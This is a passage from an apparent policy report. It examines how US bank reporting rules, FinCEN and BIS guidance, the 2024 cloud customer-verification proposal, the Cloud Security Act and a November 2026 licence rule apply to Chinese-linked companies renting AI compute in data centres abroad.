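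The card issuer still keeps a record of every charge because it has to bill its customer and settle disputes. The clearing house's own rules also require names and addresses on payments that cross the US border. The exclusion mainly affects who receives the information. The acquirer and the cloud company's bank do not get the cardholder's details the way a bank receiving a wire gets the sender's.

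The card network has even lighter duties. FinCEN and BIS name credit card operators among the firms that may process payments for evaders. But the reporting rules cited in their notice leave out the part of the regulations on card-system operators, so a network's reports are voluntary. Its main anti-money-laundering duty is to check the banks that issue its cards or sign up merchants. The issuer is therefore the firm most likely to question the 36 charges.

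The usual threshold abroad is lower. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, lets countries set a threshold of up to 1,000 dollars or euros for cross-border wires. Below that amount, banks should still collect and pass on both parties' names and account numbers, but need not verify them unless they suspect a crime. The Federal Reserve Board and FinCEN noted in 2020 that the European Union and the vast majority of jurisdictions had adopted the 1,000 threshold. A cross-border wire of $2,500 would therefore carry verified sender details under the FATF standard, while the US travel rule would not require any. The FATF standard exempts card purchases of goods and services as long as the card number accompanies the payment.

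The thresholds make little difference to either payment in the example. The $90,000 wire is far above all of them, and the $3,000 rule would not apply to the card charges even if each were ten times as large. A lower US threshold would matter for small wires, money transmitters and crypto exchanges that hold customers' coins.

### Structuring, and how banks add up small payments

Structuring means splitting a sum into smaller payments to stay below a reporting or recordkeeping threshold. US law makes this a crime if the purpose is to evade the cash reports or the $3,000 recordkeeping rule, even when the money was legally obtained and the purchase is lawful. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the offender is also breaking another US law or the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

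To prove structuring, prosecutors have to show that the customer meant to avoid financial recordkeeping rules. In the example, the cloud company's billing system determined the size of the charges, and the $3,000 rule does not apply to them anyway. A bank would have more reason for suspicion if a customer paid a $90,000 monthly invoice in 36 wires. A company that spreads its compute over several accounts to look smaller to BIS may be breaking export rules, but this is not structuring unless it also means to avoid the financial recordkeeping rules.

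Banks use monitoring software to find patterns in small payments. A typical rule adds up what a customer has paid each recipient over a rolling period, perhaps 30 days. The software raises an alert if the total or the number of payments is far higher than usual for that customer or for similar customers. An analyst then examines the alert and either closes it or drafts a suspicious activity report.

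This works for small sums. FinCEN analysed about 2,000 reports of possible terrorist financing that money transmitters filed between 2016 and 2019. The reports referred to about 1.29 million transfers, or roughly 645 each.

The issuer's software should easily flag $90,000 in charges from one cloud company, but an analyst will find it much harder to say what is wrong with them. A growing software company's cloud bill can multiply within a year, and the recipient is a well-known business. The analyst could reasonably close the alert unless they know that the cardholder has a parent company in Shanghai and that this matters for the compute in question.

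The totals also cover only the payments that a single institution can see. If the renter pays from accounts at three banks, each bank sees only part of the spending. A legal safe harbour lets US institutions share information about suspected money laundering or terrorist financing, but one of them must first suspect it. The cloud company has a better view of a single customer account because payments from every bank go towards the same bill.

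A bank already faces a difficulty at $90,000, however many payments a whole cluster would take. Its software can find the spending, but its analyst has no clear description of what suspicious compute spending looks like. FinCEN and BIS could supply one.

### What FinCEN and BIS have told banks to look for

The two agencies first asked banks to watch for evasion of export controls on Russia, in alerts issued in June 2022 and May 2023. According to Paul, Weiss, banks then filed reports covering nearly $1 billion, which gave BIS agents leads and supported new additions to the Entity List. In November 2023 the agencies extended the request to the rest of the world and asked banks to mark relevant reports with the key term "FIN-2023-GLOBALEXPORT" so that investigators could find them. FinCEN (2023) said BIS uses such reports in its investigations, and that a strike force led by BIS and the Justice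 Department prioritizes cases involving advanced semiconductors.

The 2023 notice lists thirteen red flags, none of which is about rented compute. Many concern shipped goods: a trading company or mail centre as the final recipient, a phone number that doesn't match the destination country, an unusual shipping route. The notice also tells banks to review commodity descriptions and names AI chips and GPUs among the commodities that deserve scrutiny. An invoice for servers might well mention GPUs, but an invoice for rented compute may say only "cloud services".

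Some of these red flags could still happen to fit a rental. The renter might have almost no web presence, refuse to explain who owns it, or change the route of a payment at the last minute. Another red flag is shared ownership with a company on the Entity List. It arguably applied to hardware payments to Aivres, since Inspur, which is on the list, owns a third of Aivres's parent. But it would not have applied to the rent INF Tech owed Indosat for using Aivres servers, unless INF Tech or Indosat had its own ownership tie to a company on the list.

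BIS's *Bureau of Industry and Security Issues New Guidance to Financial Institutions* (2024) went further and addressed banks' own liability. General Prohibition 10 of the export rules bars anyone, including foreign banks, from financing or servicing an item subject to those rules while knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur in connection with it. As in the 2009 cloud opinion, awareness of a high probability of a violation counts as knowledge, and a bank cannot escape liability by deliberately ignoring the facts. Paul, Weiss observed in *Commerce's BIS Issues Guidance to Financial Institutions on Export Control Compliance* (2024) that this appeared to be the first time BIS had formally indicated that it could act against banks directly.

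BIS singled out four warning signs that may be enough to establish knowledge:

- The customer refuses to give details of end users, intended uses or ownership.
- A party's name matches or resembles one on a restricted-party list.
- A party shares an address with a company on the Entity List or the main US sanctions list, or uses an address that BIS has identified as high-risk.
- The payer suddenly reroutes a payment that was due to come from a country of concern.

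A bank that finds one of these after a payment and cannot resolve it should refuse further transactions with the parties involved. BIS recommended real-time screening only for payments likely to relate to exports, and only against certain lists, including its Denied Persons List, named military-intelligence users and part of the Entity List. Banks should screen the payer and payee named in the payment message, but BIS did not expect them to ask for more names just for this purpose. In the $90,000 wire, a bank following this advice would check the Singapore company and the Malaysian operator but would not have to ask for the name of the Shanghai parent.

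General Prohibition 10 also had little application to most of the rentals described so far. It requires a violation involving a controlled item, and the rent was lawful if the provider had acquired the chips lawfully. A bank that knew the chips had been exported illegally could have been at risk, but it could not have learned this from the rent payments alone.

BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) includes a red flag about rented compute, but it is addressed to chip suppliers rather than banks. It warns them about cloud providers that do not or cannot affirm that their users are headquartered outside China. It also advises extra scrutiny of data centres with the infrastructure to run more than 10 megawatts of advanced servers, because they could give Chinese companies access to many chips for training AI. A lender to a data centre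 would normally know its capacity and might know its main tenants, but a bank that only processes the rental payments would not know either.

Under the same guidance, a "US person", which includes an American bank, may need a licence to provide support that it knows will help train an AI model for a Chinese company, if it also knows that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. BIS's 2024 guidance gives financing as an example of support. In *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*, Morrison Foerster reads BIS's accompanying policy statement the same way and names financial institutions alongside data centres. But a bank that handles monthly rent for compute will rarely know that its customer is training a model, let alone that the model is for military intelligence.

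Under the licence rule of November 2026, some large rentals to Chinese companies involve chips that need a licence. If a bank knows that a data centre is using such chips without one, General Prohibition 10 could plausibly apply to the bank's services to the data centre. The 2023 notice and the 2024 guidance predate the rule and do not explain how a bank would recognise such a case. A joint alert could do so, for instance by telling banks to look for large recurring payments from Chinese-owned companies to data-centre operators in certain countries. BIS (2026) says that the rule was written by and at the direction of the Treasury (FinCEN's parent department) and the National Security Council.

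### The withdrawal of the $250 proposal

While export controls on compute became stricter in 2026, the US government was loosening several of its financial reporting rules. The oldest proposal it dropped, from October 2020, would have lowered the Federal Reserve and FinCEN's recordkeeping threshold from $3,000 to $250 for transfers that begin or end outside the United States, and made the same change to FinCEN's travel rule. It would also have stated explicitly that both rules cover cryptocurrency.

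Both agencies withdrew the plan effective 9 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026). They cited the years that had passed and changes in crypto markets and the law. Both thresholds stay at $3,000, and the plan's clarification on cryptocurrency also lapses. A month earlier, FinCEN had withdrawn two other crypto proposals, on self-hosted wallets and mixing services, which it described as part of the administration's deregulatory agenda (FinCEN, 2026).

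The agencies originally based their case on evidence that suspicious transfers are often small. In the terrorist-financing reports, the median transfer was $255 and about 71% were for $500 or less. The median was $283 across about 78,000 transfers in 363 separate reports on possible fentanyl trafficking. The agencies also cited prosecutions, including that of a man who had wired $250 to a terrorist organisation. They expected the cost to be low, since some institutions already kept these records and data storage had become cheaper.

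These figures show that people suspected of serious crimes send small sums. They are weaker evidence for a lower threshold, because every transfer came from a report that a money transmitter had filed under the existing rules. They do not show how many suspicious transfers the transmitters missed, or how the amounts compare with ordinary remittances, which are also often a few hundred dollars. The agencies' better argument was that some institutions do not recognise or keep records of suspicious activity below $3,000, and that a pattern may appear only when somebody combines the records.

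Banks objected to the cost from the start. In November 2020, the American Bankers Association called for the agencies to withdraw the proposed rule, as reported in ABA Banking Journal's *ABA Urges Withdrawal of Proposed Rule Lowering Reporting Threshold for Funds Transfers* (2020). The agencies received nearly 3,000 comments, though many were form letters. Some commenters warned of the burden on small institutions, and others warned that people sending money to relatives would turn to services with less oversight. In that case, a lower threshold could leave investigators with fewer records. Some commenters wanted a higher threshold because the $3,000 limit dates from 1995. Adjusted for inflation, it would be more than $6,000 today.

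Privacy is another argument against the additional records, since most would have described lawful transfers, many of them by migrants supporting their families. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Miller* (1976) that customers have no constitutional expectation of privacy in records held by their bank, so investigators can generally obtain them without a warrant. Every extension of recordkeeping therefore lets the government obtain more information this way.

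On the law enforcement side, the Justice Department's money-laundering section, the Drug Enforcement Administration, the tax service and the Secret Service all supported a lower threshold. But the Justice Department section had also warned in 2006 that criminals might split payments to stay under a new limit, and that these small transfers would be hard to tell from legitimate ones. Small compute payments have the same problem, since a GPU bill split into small payments looks much like the bills of many small companies.

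The withdrawal probably has a limited effect on the monitoring of payments for rented compute. The lower threshold would have added names to small cross-border wires and, with the clarification, to small transfers through crypto exchanges. It would not have covered card charges or added the type of chip to any payment record, and the large offshore contracts were already far above the existing threshold.

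### Company ownership and bank monitoring

The Corporate Transparency Act had required most small companies in the United States to tell FinCEN who owned them, which could have helped identify a real user. Morrison Foerster explains that a final rule, effective from 14 August 2026, permanently exempts companies formed in the United States. Foreign companies registered to do business in a US state must still report, but only their non-US owners.

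This change hardly affects the $90,000 wire, because a Singapore company that does no business in the United States would not have had to report anyway. It matters more if the renter uses an American shell company to open a cloud account. An investigator can no longer look up that company's owner in a central FinCEN database, and has to find its bank and ask for its file on the company.

Banks still have to identify the owners of their business customers. Under a 2016 rule, they generally record each person who owns at least 25% of the company and one person who controls it. On 17 November 2026, FinCEN proposed making permanent an existing exception that lets banks avoid collecting this information again each time the same company opens another account. Comments are due by 19 January 2027. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) welcomes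 the proposal because repeated collection causes a lot of friction and has little value. The proposal seems reasonable as long as banks notice when a company changes hands after opening an earlier account.

The case for ending the central database is again mostly about cost and privacy. The database required millions of ordinary businesses to file personal details, although very few had anything to hide. The case against ending it is that the remaining records are scattered across banks, so an investigator has to know which bank to ask. Bank files also cover only the bank's own customer. If a reseller holds the account, they identify the reseller's owners and not those of the company using the GPUs. A central database would not have linked the payment to that company's owners either.

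The proposed changes to bank monitoring could have a larger practical effect. FinCEN and three bank regulators proposed them in April 2026, and the Federal Reserve followed in July. Banks would build FinCEN's priorities into their risk assessments and concentrate on higher-risk customers. Supervisors would concentrate on "significant or systemic" failures instead of isolated or technical ones. A bank would then have less reason to spend time on harmless alerts, but also less reason to study an unusual cloud bill unless FinCEN had identified compute rental as a risk.

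Regulators still punish serious failures. FinCEN imposed a $125 million penalty on UBS Financial Services in August 2026, its largest ever against a broker-dealer. Bank of America was fined $1.2 billion in October (Meizlish, 2026, *Bank of America Hit With Historic $1.2 Billion Fine for Illicit Finance*). FinCEN also continues to warn banks about particular threats. On 30 October it urged them to flag suspicious cross-border transfers directed by foreign agents (EconoTimes, 2026, *FinCEN Cites $8 Billion in Potentially Suspicious Payment Flows*).

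Banks can also question customers more freely than many had assumed. In September 2026, FinCEN and the bank regulators confirmed that asking about the purpose of a transaction or the source of funds does not breach the secrecy of suspicious activity reports. A bank could therefore ask the Singapore company what it had bought for $90,000 and who was using it. The company might answer with an invoice listing the chips and hours, which the bank would not otherwise have seen.

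## The 2024 US proposal to make cloud companies verify foreign customers

A cloud company knows which chips a customer rented and for how many hours, because it writes the invoice, but it may know much less about who the customer is. US law requires banks to identify their customers but puts no general duty to do so on cloud companies, which normally ask for an email address and a payment method. On 29 January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), that would have made American cloud companies verify foreign customers and record how they paid.

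### Two executive orders

The proposal stemmed from Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed on 19 January 2021, the day before his first term ended. The order responded to foreign hackers who rented American servers for theft and espionage, then moved to new ones before investigators could catch up. They could also rent through foreign resellers that kept no record of their customers' identities. The order told the Commerce secretary to propose rules for verifying foreign customers and allowed the secretary to restrict accounts used for cyberattacks. Commerce invited comments on the idea in September 2021 and received 21.

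President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI, issued on 30 October 2023, called for rules requiring foreign resellers of American cloud services to verify their customers, and American providers to report foreign customers who trained large AI models. In the White House's *Letters to the Speaker of the House and President of the Senate* (2023), sent the same day, the president linked the order to a national emergency over malicious cyber activity, in place since 2015. This legal basis helps explain why the proposal focuses on AI models that could assist cyberattacks. The proposal was not an export control, and it applied whether or not the customer could lawfully have bought the chips.

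### Which companies it covered

The proposal applies to "infrastructure as a service" (IaaS), which means renting out processing, storage or networks on which customers can run software they choose. The definition includes free trials, shares of a machine and whole machines reserved for one customer, so it covers both on-demand GPUs and dedicated clusters.

A US provider is any US person that offers such a service. US persons include companies organised under US law, their foreign branches and anyone located in the United States. American resellers count as providers, but they could adopt the checks of the company they buy from. BIS agreed to leave out foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies after several commenters argued in 2021 that including them would go beyond the executive order.

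The proposal would apply to foreign resellers indirectly, through the US providers whose services they sell. A provider would have to make sure that each foreign reseller ran a compliant customer identification programme, and give Commerce a copy of the reseller's programme within ten days of a request. If the provider knew that a reseller had failed to fix a problem, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days.

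### The customer identification programme

Each provider would write its own customer identification programme, suited to its size and risks. It would first determine whether the customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons. Beneficial owners are defined much as in the rules for banks, as individuals who own at least 25% of the customer or have substantial control over it. If they were all US persons, the other duties would not apply. A single foreign beneficial owner would trigger those duties, even for a company formed in Delaware.

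Before opening an account for a foreign customer or one with a foreign beneficial owner, the provider would collect at least:

- the name, including every name under which a company does business
- the address and the locations from which the customer will use the service
- for a company, the jurisdiction where it is organised and the names of its beneficial owners
- the means and source of payment
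- an email address and telephone number
- the IP addresses used to reach or manage the account, with the date and time of each use

The payment details listed in the rule text are the credit card number, account number, customer identifier, transaction identifier, "virtual currency wallet or wallet address identifier", and any other payment source or type. A provider that accepted cryptocurrency would therefore have kept the wallet address in the same file as the customer's name, a link that the blockchain does not show.

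Although the proposal refers to the "means and source" of payment, it lists only identifiers that show which card, account or wallet was used. It does not explicitly require the provider to find out who put the money there.

The provider would then verify the customer's identity using documents, other evidence or both, until it had a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was. BIS decided not to require national identification numbers because it considered such a requirement unduly burdensome and unnecessary. The provider would also have to explain in its programme when it would refuse, restrict or close an account it could not verify.

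Providers would keep the records for at least two years after the customer closed or last used the account. They would recheck the information periodically, and customers would have to tell them about new beneficial owners.

Once a year, each provider would certify to Commerce that it had reviewed and updated its programme. The certification would describe its verification tools, list its foreign resellers, and give its number of customers and the number of foreign accounts it had not verified. It would not include individual customers' payment details, which would normally stay with the provider until investigators requested them. BIS asked for comments on whether cloud companies should have to report warning signs, as banks do, but did not propose requiring it.

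### A shell company with a prepaid card

Suppose the Singapore company with the Shanghai parent forms a shell company in Delaware. The shell opens an account with an American cloud company and pays with a prepaid card. Without the rule, the cloud company may see only an American business name, an email address and a working card.

Under the proposal, the cloud company would have to ask who owned or controlled the shell company. If the shell company said all its beneficial owners were American, the cloud company would have to check this with "reasonable due diligence". If it found that someone in Shanghai controlled the shell company, it would have to collect and verify that person's details before opening the account.

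The file might still not show where the parent is headquartered, the fact that matters most for export controls. Beneficial owners are individuals, so the required list of them might not include the parent company. If no individual owned 25% of the parent, the only name on the list might be a manager's.

The proposal does not name prepaid cards, but its catch-all wording covers them. The cloud provider would record the card number and could still accept the card. Investigators could later ask the card's issuer who bought it, though the issuer may know little about the buyer. If the shell company had also presented a false owner with convincing papers, the cloud provider's whole customer file could be wrong. The proposal would make such deception harder and leave more evidence, but a careful impostor could still pass the checks.

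### Reports on AI training

The proposal would also require a provider to report to Commerce within 15 days if it knew that a transaction with a foreign customer could result in the training of a large AI model that might aid cyberattacks. "Knowledge" has the same broad meaning as in export-control law. Foreign resellers would report to their American supplier, which would pass the report on.

The report would have contained the customer's identity and payment details, the estimated number of computing operations in the training run, its expected dates and the customer's security practices. A garbled phrase in the text also appears to ask for the model of AI chip. Together, these details would have shown who was using the compute, how much, on which chips and for what purpose, which no single bank record does. The report would also have been the only routine way for payment details to reach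 the government under the proposal.

BIS left open which models would count. It planned to publish the technical conditions later and said they might include the amount of compute used in training.

In one of BIS's examples, an American company invests in a foreign AI developer and provides part of the investment as credits for its own cloud service. The developer can then train a model without paying a cloud bill in cash, so a bank might miss the deal entirely. The American company would still have to report the deal if it had reason to believe that the developer would use the credits to train a model of concern.

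### Special measures, exemptions and penalties

Commerce could also take "special measures" against foreign customers or resellers linked to cyberattacks. It could prohibit their accounts or set conditions on them, for a particular person or company or for foreign persons in a whole country. It would first have to consult other departments and consider the harm to legitimate business. Each measure could last up to 365 days unless Commerce extended it. Measures would start 30 days after publication according to the proposal's explanatory part, but the rule text gives providers at least 180 days. Training an ordinary commercial model on rented GPUs would not be a ground for a special measure.

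A provider could apply for an exemption from customer identification if it ran a good programme for detecting abuse. The programme would look for warning signs and respond to them, for instance by "allowing only certain trusted methods of payment". This is the closest the proposal comes to screening customers by how they pay, and an exempt provider might well have refused the prepaid card. Exempt providers would still have had to report AI training.

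The maximum civil penalty was $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. Wilful violations could bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

### Operators that own their chips

A Malaysian operator that owns its GPUs, runs them in Malaysia and resells no American cloud service appears to fall outside the proposal. It is not a US person, and its service is not a US product, which the proposal defines as a service that a US person owns or that runs on US territory. Using chips designed by an American company does not change this. The rule would therefore probably not have required Indosat, Aolani, Datasection and Megaspeed to identify their Chinese customers, at least for compute on their own machines. However, conditions in the export licences for their chips can require such operators to check their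 customers.

Whether the rule would cover Google's or Microsoft's rentals to Chinese firms abroad would depend on which company signed the contract. An American company that owned the machines and dealt with the customer itself would be covered, even if the machines were in Malaysia. A foreign subsidiary with its own machines would not be, although it might count as a foreign reseller if it sold its parent's service. Excluding subsidiaries would therefore leave some uncertainty about how the rule applied to even the largest American clouds.

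### The research case for checking compute customers

The customer checks in Executive Order 13984 were a response to hacking, but Egan and Heim (2023) argued for applying KYC to AI compute in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. The paper came out the same month as Executive Order 14110, and Microsoft had already proposed something similar.

Egan and Heim argue that rented compute is easier to control than exported chips. A provider can switch off a rented chip at any time and already knows how much compute each customer uses, whereas a government cannot recall an exported chip or prevent its owner from combining it with others. The United States could therefore allow small rentals to Chinese companies and block the largest. Egan and Heim oppose a blanket ban because it could reduce American providers' market share while China developed its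 own supply or found access elsewhere.

In Egan and Heim's scheme, the government would set a compute threshold with industry's help and revise it as technology changed. Providers would check for fraud, keep records and report customers that matched a high-risk profile. The government could require them to refuse particular customers. Egan and Heim also want providers to cooperate, since a customer could otherwise divide its work among several of them.

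They would define the threshold by the total number of computing operations. Providers already bill by chip-hour, and can convert chip-hours into operations if they know the chip's speed. A threshold in total operations therefore corresponds roughly to a sum of money, unlike a threshold in TPP, which makes it useful for financial monitoring. For example, 10²⁶ operations at the B200's full 16-bit speed take about 12.3 million GPU-hours, which would cost about $37 million at $3 per GPU-hour. Real training runs are slower, so the true cost would be higher.

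Heim and other co-authors extended the idea in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which examines whether providers could verify identities, classify workloads and account for the compute customers use. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) goes further by proposing a scheme that would deny large amounts of compute to unverified users and could be combined with chips that automatically report large-scale use.

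Unlike Egan and Heim's scheme, the 2024 proposal sets no minimum rental size for its identity checks, so they would apply to a foreign customer renting one small server as well as to one renting 10,000 GPUs. Many of the objections to the proposal follow from this choice.

### What the critics objected to

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents web hosts, data centres and other internet companies, argued that the definition of infrastructure was far too broad. It warned that the wording could cover blogging platforms and cloud storage. BIS had said that the definition would include proxy services and content delivery networks, which keep copies of web pages close to their readers. BIS estimated that the proposal would affect between 25 and 1,837 companies, but the coalition pointed to a census category of more than 17,000 businesses as a better fit for the definition.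 BIS chose the broad wording because hackers use many kinds of service, a reason that applies less to AI training, which needs powerful chips.

ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from a technology policy think tank in Washington, raises the related objection that a provider cannot tell which customers are foreign unless Americans prove that they are not. The proposal exempted purely American accounts, but only after the provider had established that they were American. The objection seems right, although a size threshold would spare most American customers from having to prove it.

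The two sides' cost estimates also differed widely. BIS expected each identity check to take 20 minutes and cost $39, and estimated the total annual cost to industry at between about $270,000 and $172 million. The coalition cited a survey in which banks spent $500 to $4,500 on each customer review. One of its members estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million just to set up a programme.

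BIS's figure is probably too low. BIS counted a manager's time but not the new sign-up systems, and assumed that each company opens only 100 to 1,000 affected accounts a year. But the survey is a poor guide too, since a bank's review of a corporate client can involve much more than the proposal's minimum checks. For a rental worth millions of dollars, even $4,500 would be a small expense.

Critics also doubted that the checks would stop anyone. Voci (2024), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, noted that hackers already use prepaid cards, temporary phone numbers and stolen credentials. ITIF added shell companies and verified accounts bought on the black market to the list. The coalition quoted a presidential advisory committee's September 2023 conclusion that identity checks on foreign customers would be unlikely to reduce abuse of American infrastructure.

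The committee's finding is strong evidence about hackers, who may need only a cheap server for a few hours. A company that trains a large model needs thousands of GPUs for weeks, along with a contract and technical support, and keeping up a false identity through all of that would be much harder. The finding therefore does not settle whether checks would work for large compute rentals. In *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, Feldgoise and Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology supported the customer checks as an important step despite their limits.

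They were more cautious about the AI reports and recommended that BIS delay these until allies had adopted matching rules. Waiting for allies would partly address the fear that customers would switch to foreign providers that ask fewer questions. ITIF and the Chamber expected such losses mainly in Europe, where concern about American access to data was already strong. The Chamber suggested checking only customers from countries of concern, or at least exempting those from allied countries. That would reduce the burden, but a provider that looked only at where a customer was registered could miss a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore.

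The critics partly disagreed about what providers can see. The coalition said that providers could not monitor workloads, so they could not know when a customer was training an AI model. ITIF argued that cloud companies generally do not see what their customers are doing, whereas banks see the content of transactions. But the Chamber accepted that a provider normally knows the amount of compute, the type of chip and the period of use, and proposed basing the AI reports on these facts. It suggested a threshold of 10²⁶ operations within three months on controlled chips.

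At the B200's full 16-bit speed, the 36,000 chips that ByteDance planned to use in Malaysia would reach this threshold in about two weeks, while INF Tech's 2,300 would take more than seven months. The Chamber's test would therefore identify the largest clusters without anyone inspecting the customer's work, but it would miss some that matter to export-control officials. ITIF warned that customers could stay just below any such threshold.

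The proposal raised privacy concerns because providers would have to store sensitive details, perhaps including scans of identity documents, which hackers could steal. The coalition added that people living under repressive governments might lose access to private internet services. The proposal also conflicted with the Stored Communications Act, which generally forbids cloud companies to disclose customer records to the government without legal process, the customer's consent or another exception. The Chamber said BIS had not explained how the AI reports could be lawful under the act.

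The Chamber also asked for an exemption for public blockchain networks, arguing that they have no central company to check identities. The same difficulty arises for decentralised GPU marketplaces.

### Where the proposal stands

Commerce has not issued a final rule. Comments closed on 29 April 2024, and President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. The duties for foreign resellers and the AI reports came from that order, so Commerce would probably need a new legal basis for them. The revocation did not cover Executive Order 13984, which still provides a basis for customer checks and special measures. The proposal listed only this order as its formal authority.

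FR Tracker, a website that follows federal rules, lists no matching final rule on its page *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). This is weak evidence that none was issued, because the site had not processed the proposal's text. But in 2026 members of Congress were still discussing identity checks as something a new law might introduce.

### The Cloud Security Act

On 26 June 2026, two members of the House of Representatives introduced a much lighter measure, the Cloud Security Act. It would let cloud providers voluntarily tell Commerce about suspected misuse by customers linked to US adversaries, according to the Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026). The bill addresses the kind of legal conflict the Chamber had raised, since a provider that reports a suspicious customer today may be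 breaking the law.

| | 2024 proposal | Cloud Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Required for foreign customers | None in the announced terms |
| Payment details | Provider must collect and keep them | No new duty to collect them |
| Reports to Commerce | Required for some AI training | Voluntary, for suspected misuse |

The bill's other sponsor, John Moolenaar, said it would require providers to verify their users' identity, but the announcement describes voluntary reporting. The Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation To Close Loophole* (2026) likewise describes giving providers tools to flag suspicious behaviour.

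If reporting is voluntary and identity checks are not required, the quality of the reports will depend on what providers already know. In the Delaware example, the cloud company could lawfully report its suspicions, but it might have none, because it was not required to ask who owned the shell. The 2024 proposal would have given the company that information but did not resolve whether it could lawfully pass it on, so voluntary reporting and identity checks would work better together than either would alone.

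The House passed a broader bill, the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access*, 2026). The bill would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items, as it already regulates exports. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects rules under such an authority to make cloud providers verify that buyers and end users are unrestricted or have a licence. BIS could penalise companies in the United States and abroad, so these checks could apply to the Malaysian operator that the 2024 proposal left out.

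## The November 2026 licence rule for data centres that serve Chinese firms

The Remote Access Security Act has passed only the House, so BIS still has no general power over remote access. On 16 November 2026 it used its existing powers to issue a rule about the chips inside rented data centres, and the rule took effect three days later. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide more than a set amount of compute to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country.

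The rule is an interim final rule, so it took effect before the public could comment. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the document runs to 132 pages and that Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip the usual advance notice and comment. Comments are open until 19 January 2027, and BIS could still change the details. The rule calls AI "super intelligence" throughout because an executive order changed the government's term for it.

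### The steps before the rule

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and taken limited steps to restrict cloud access. On 13 May 2025, two days before the rule was to take effect, BIS announced that it would not enforce it and would issue a replacement "in the future", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. The replacement came eighteen months later. In the meantime, the old rule remained in the regulations, and Congress's auditor, the GAO, examined whether the Congressional Review Act applied to its rescission (*U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, 2026).

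BIS addressed the gap through guidance and licence conditions. The May 2025 guidance on training AI models for Chinese companies applied to chip suppliers as well as banks, but only if they knew that the model was meant for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Few suppliers would know that, so the guidance did not restrict ordinary commercial training.

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) opened case-by-case licensing for sales to China of chips such as the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), buyers had to have know-your-customer (KYC) procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access, and applicants had to list remote users. BIS also capped sales of each chip to China at half the volume sold in the United States. A month later, the Institute for Security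 and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) observed that the government was reopening chip sales to China just as Congress was trying to restrict remote access, which sent mixed signals about what the controls were for.

In guidance of 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that suppliers still need a licence to send advanced chips to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. The requirement dates from November 2023 and covers any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau, even if the company itself is elsewhere. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule had left it unclear whether the requirement still applied. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), two lawyers at Holland & Knight, call the guidance a rare weekend release.

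After that guidance, a company like Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary Apex needed a licence to take delivery of 500 B200s in Singapore or Malaysia, but not to rent the same 500 chips from a Malaysian operator.

### What the licence attaches to

The rule closes much of this gap without treating rent as an export. A new section of the export regulations, § 744.24, requires a licence to export chips from the United States, re-export them from one foreign country to another, or transfer them in-country, which means changing their user or use within a foreign country. The requirement applies if the party doing so knows that the chips will be used in a data centre that gives Chinese companies direct or indirect access to a significant volume of compute.

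The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can regulate chips that stay where they are through its controls on in-country transfers. If a Malaysian operator bought its servers for local customers and later allocates a large share of them to a Chinese company, the servers have changed use. According to BIS, the data centre's owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, must then get a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) points out that this applies even to a party that had no role in the original export.

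Consider again the Singapore company with the Shanghai parent, this time renting 500 B200s in Malaysia.

| Event | Licence under the data-centre requirement? |
|---|---|
| A California server builder ships the chips, knowing that the operator will rent them to the Singapore company | Yes, for the builder |
| The builder ships the chips for local customers and has no reason to expect Chinese ones | No |
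| The operator later gives the Singapore company access to 500 of those chips | Yes, for the operator |
| The Singapore company pays its monthly rent | No |

The rule therefore does not change the payment's status under export law. The payment may be evidence that a data centre is serving a Chinese company, and it may stop because BIS has refused the operator a licence, but BIS does not license the payment itself. The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that the rule materially narrows BIS's position that its rules do not cover cloud computing, but does not, on its face, entirely overturn it.

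The requirement covers advanced chips, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology, but not memory chips sold separately. Foreign-made products containing only a small share of controlled American parts are normally exempt from US export rules. BIS removed that exception here, so a covered American chip stays under this control even inside a foreign-made server.

### The threshold and linked data centres

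A volume of compute is "significant" if it exceeds 12 million aggregate TPP. At the ratings given earlier, that requires at least 758 H100s or 334 B200s. With eight GPUs per server, this is 95 H100 servers or 42 B200 servers.

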